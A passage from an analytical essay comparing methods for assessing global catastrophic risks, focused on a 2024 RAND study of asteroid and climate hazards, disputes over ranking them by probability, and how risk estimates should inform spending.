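A method's grade also doesn't guarantee a good result. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk from laboratory research on influenza that differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, although both teams used the same simple model. They also class Chapman's 2004 estimate of the asteroid hazard as individual judgement, because Chapman presented a lot of evidence but no specific method for drawing the conclusion from it.

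### RAND's alternative to a common scale

In a 2024 RAND assessment requested by Congress, Willis and colleagues examined six hazards, including asteroids and climate change. They described each hazard in a common format, covering its causes, its consequences, the quality of the evidence and what people could do about it, but did not try to rank all six by probability.

The consequences fall into four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. Willis and colleagues argue that deaths alone are a poor measure of catastrophe, because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still bring down governments. The other three categories let them describe harm from climate change that a table of yearly deaths would leave out.

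They do give numbers where they think the evidence allows it, such as return periods for asteroid impacts and a less than 1% chance of warming above 4°C. They consider 2°C of warming likely and expect it to be catastrophic for some regions but not for the world, while warming above 4°C could be catastrophic more widely.

The team plots the hazards on a chart of geographic reach against quality of evidence instead of ranking them. Small, medium and large asteroids and comets appear separately, and natural disasters made worse by climate change are separate from the crossing of global climate thresholds. The positions are the team's judgements, meant to guide action. Governments can make detailed plans where the evidence is good, but research and flexible strategies make more sense where it is poor.

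Dividing the hazards this way is better than giving each a single entry, but the evidence axis still combines different claims. Astronomers know much more about how often large asteroids hit than about how many people would die. For deaths, the RAND study reproduces Harris's curve from the 2010 report, including the assumed jump at the catastrophe threshold. It also gives several asteroid sizes at which global effects would start, from 140 metres for slight changes in climate to 1 km for worldwide damage to ecosystems. A single position on the chart can't show that the evidence is strong for the frequency of impacts and weak for the number of deaths.

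Readers can also overstate the findings of such an assessment. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, concludes from the RAND study that the risks of climate change are local and regional, not global. The passage he quotes makes the narrower claim that any one mechanism, such as drought or disease, might not amount to a global catastrophe. It does not rule out a global catastrophe from several mechanisms together, and elsewhere the study treats crossing some climate thresholds as a global risk.

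Pielke also quotes the finding that no published study has suggested climate change could kill a quarter of humanity in a single event, and that even a century of losses would not reach that total. The evidence for this is limited because few researchers have studied how societies might break down under severe warming. A quarter of humanity is also a very high threshold. The tournament used a tenth, and the American law behind the RAND study requires only significant harm to civilization worldwide.

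### Whether policymakers need one number

Willis and colleagues give two main reasons for not making probabilities central. The first is that there is too little evidence about many of the worst outcomes. Supervolcanoes last erupted in the distant past, and scientists have a poor understanding of how extreme climate change might unfold. Structured elicitation can help when data are scarce, but Willis and colleagues think it would probably be inadequate for dangers that are very new or very poorly understood. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, similarly finds that estimates of extinction risk are deeply uncertain, because extinction would require extremely rare or unprecedented events.

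Their other reason is that the six hazards are too different to compare mainly by probability. A step-by-step account of how each disaster could unfold also shows where people could intervene, which a probability alone would not. For an asteroid, they could detect it earlier, deflect it, evacuate the impact area or store food.

Boslough argued for a common number on the grounds that policymakers need an objective basis for setting priorities. He said that including both figures in the table was the only way to provide one. Beard and colleagues also think that setting priorities requires quantified risks, but they want researchers to state their methods and uncertainty much more clearly.

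Boslough's argument about yearly deaths is stronger than RAND's. The gap between the two hazards is so large that even serious errors would not change which one kills more people. If the WHO figure were ten times too high, climate change would still have killed 15,000 people a year, more than 160 times Harris's figure for asteroids. The committee could have printed a range with a note on how researchers had estimated it, which would have given readers more information than leaving the row out.

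For global catastrophes, RAND's caution is easier to defend. Boslough put the chance of more than 4°C of warming above 20%, Hausfather puts it just under 5% on current policies, and Willis and colleagues put it below 1%. These estimates come from different years and rest on different or unstated assumptions about emissions. Temperature is also the part of the problem scientists understand best. Estimating the probability of catastrophe requires judging how societies would respond as well, and experts disagree far more about that.

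Readers can still calculate a ratio when a report omits one. Dividing RAND's limit of 1% for warming above 4°C by the 0.0003% chance that an object 3 km wide hits within 30 years would suggest that a climate catastrophe is up to 3,300 times as likely. That ratio would mean very little, because the climate figure has no date, the asteroid figure doesn't account for decades of surveys, and neither gives the chance that many people die. Willis and colleagues could have prevented this mistake by stating the period and assumptions beside each number, without having to rank the hazards.

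Even a reliable common number would not settle how to spend money. It measures the size of a problem, but a budget should also depend on how much the next dollar would reduce that problem. Surveys cut the expected deaths from large asteroids from about 1,000 a year to about 100, so they may have been a good investment even though climate change kills far more people. The superforecasters in the tournament made the same distinction. They considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, and after the tournament they gave nuclear risk the largest share of an imaginary $50 billion to be spent from scratch. But they gave AI risk the largest share of an imaginary $10,000 to be added to existing budgets, perhaps because they thought it was underfunded.
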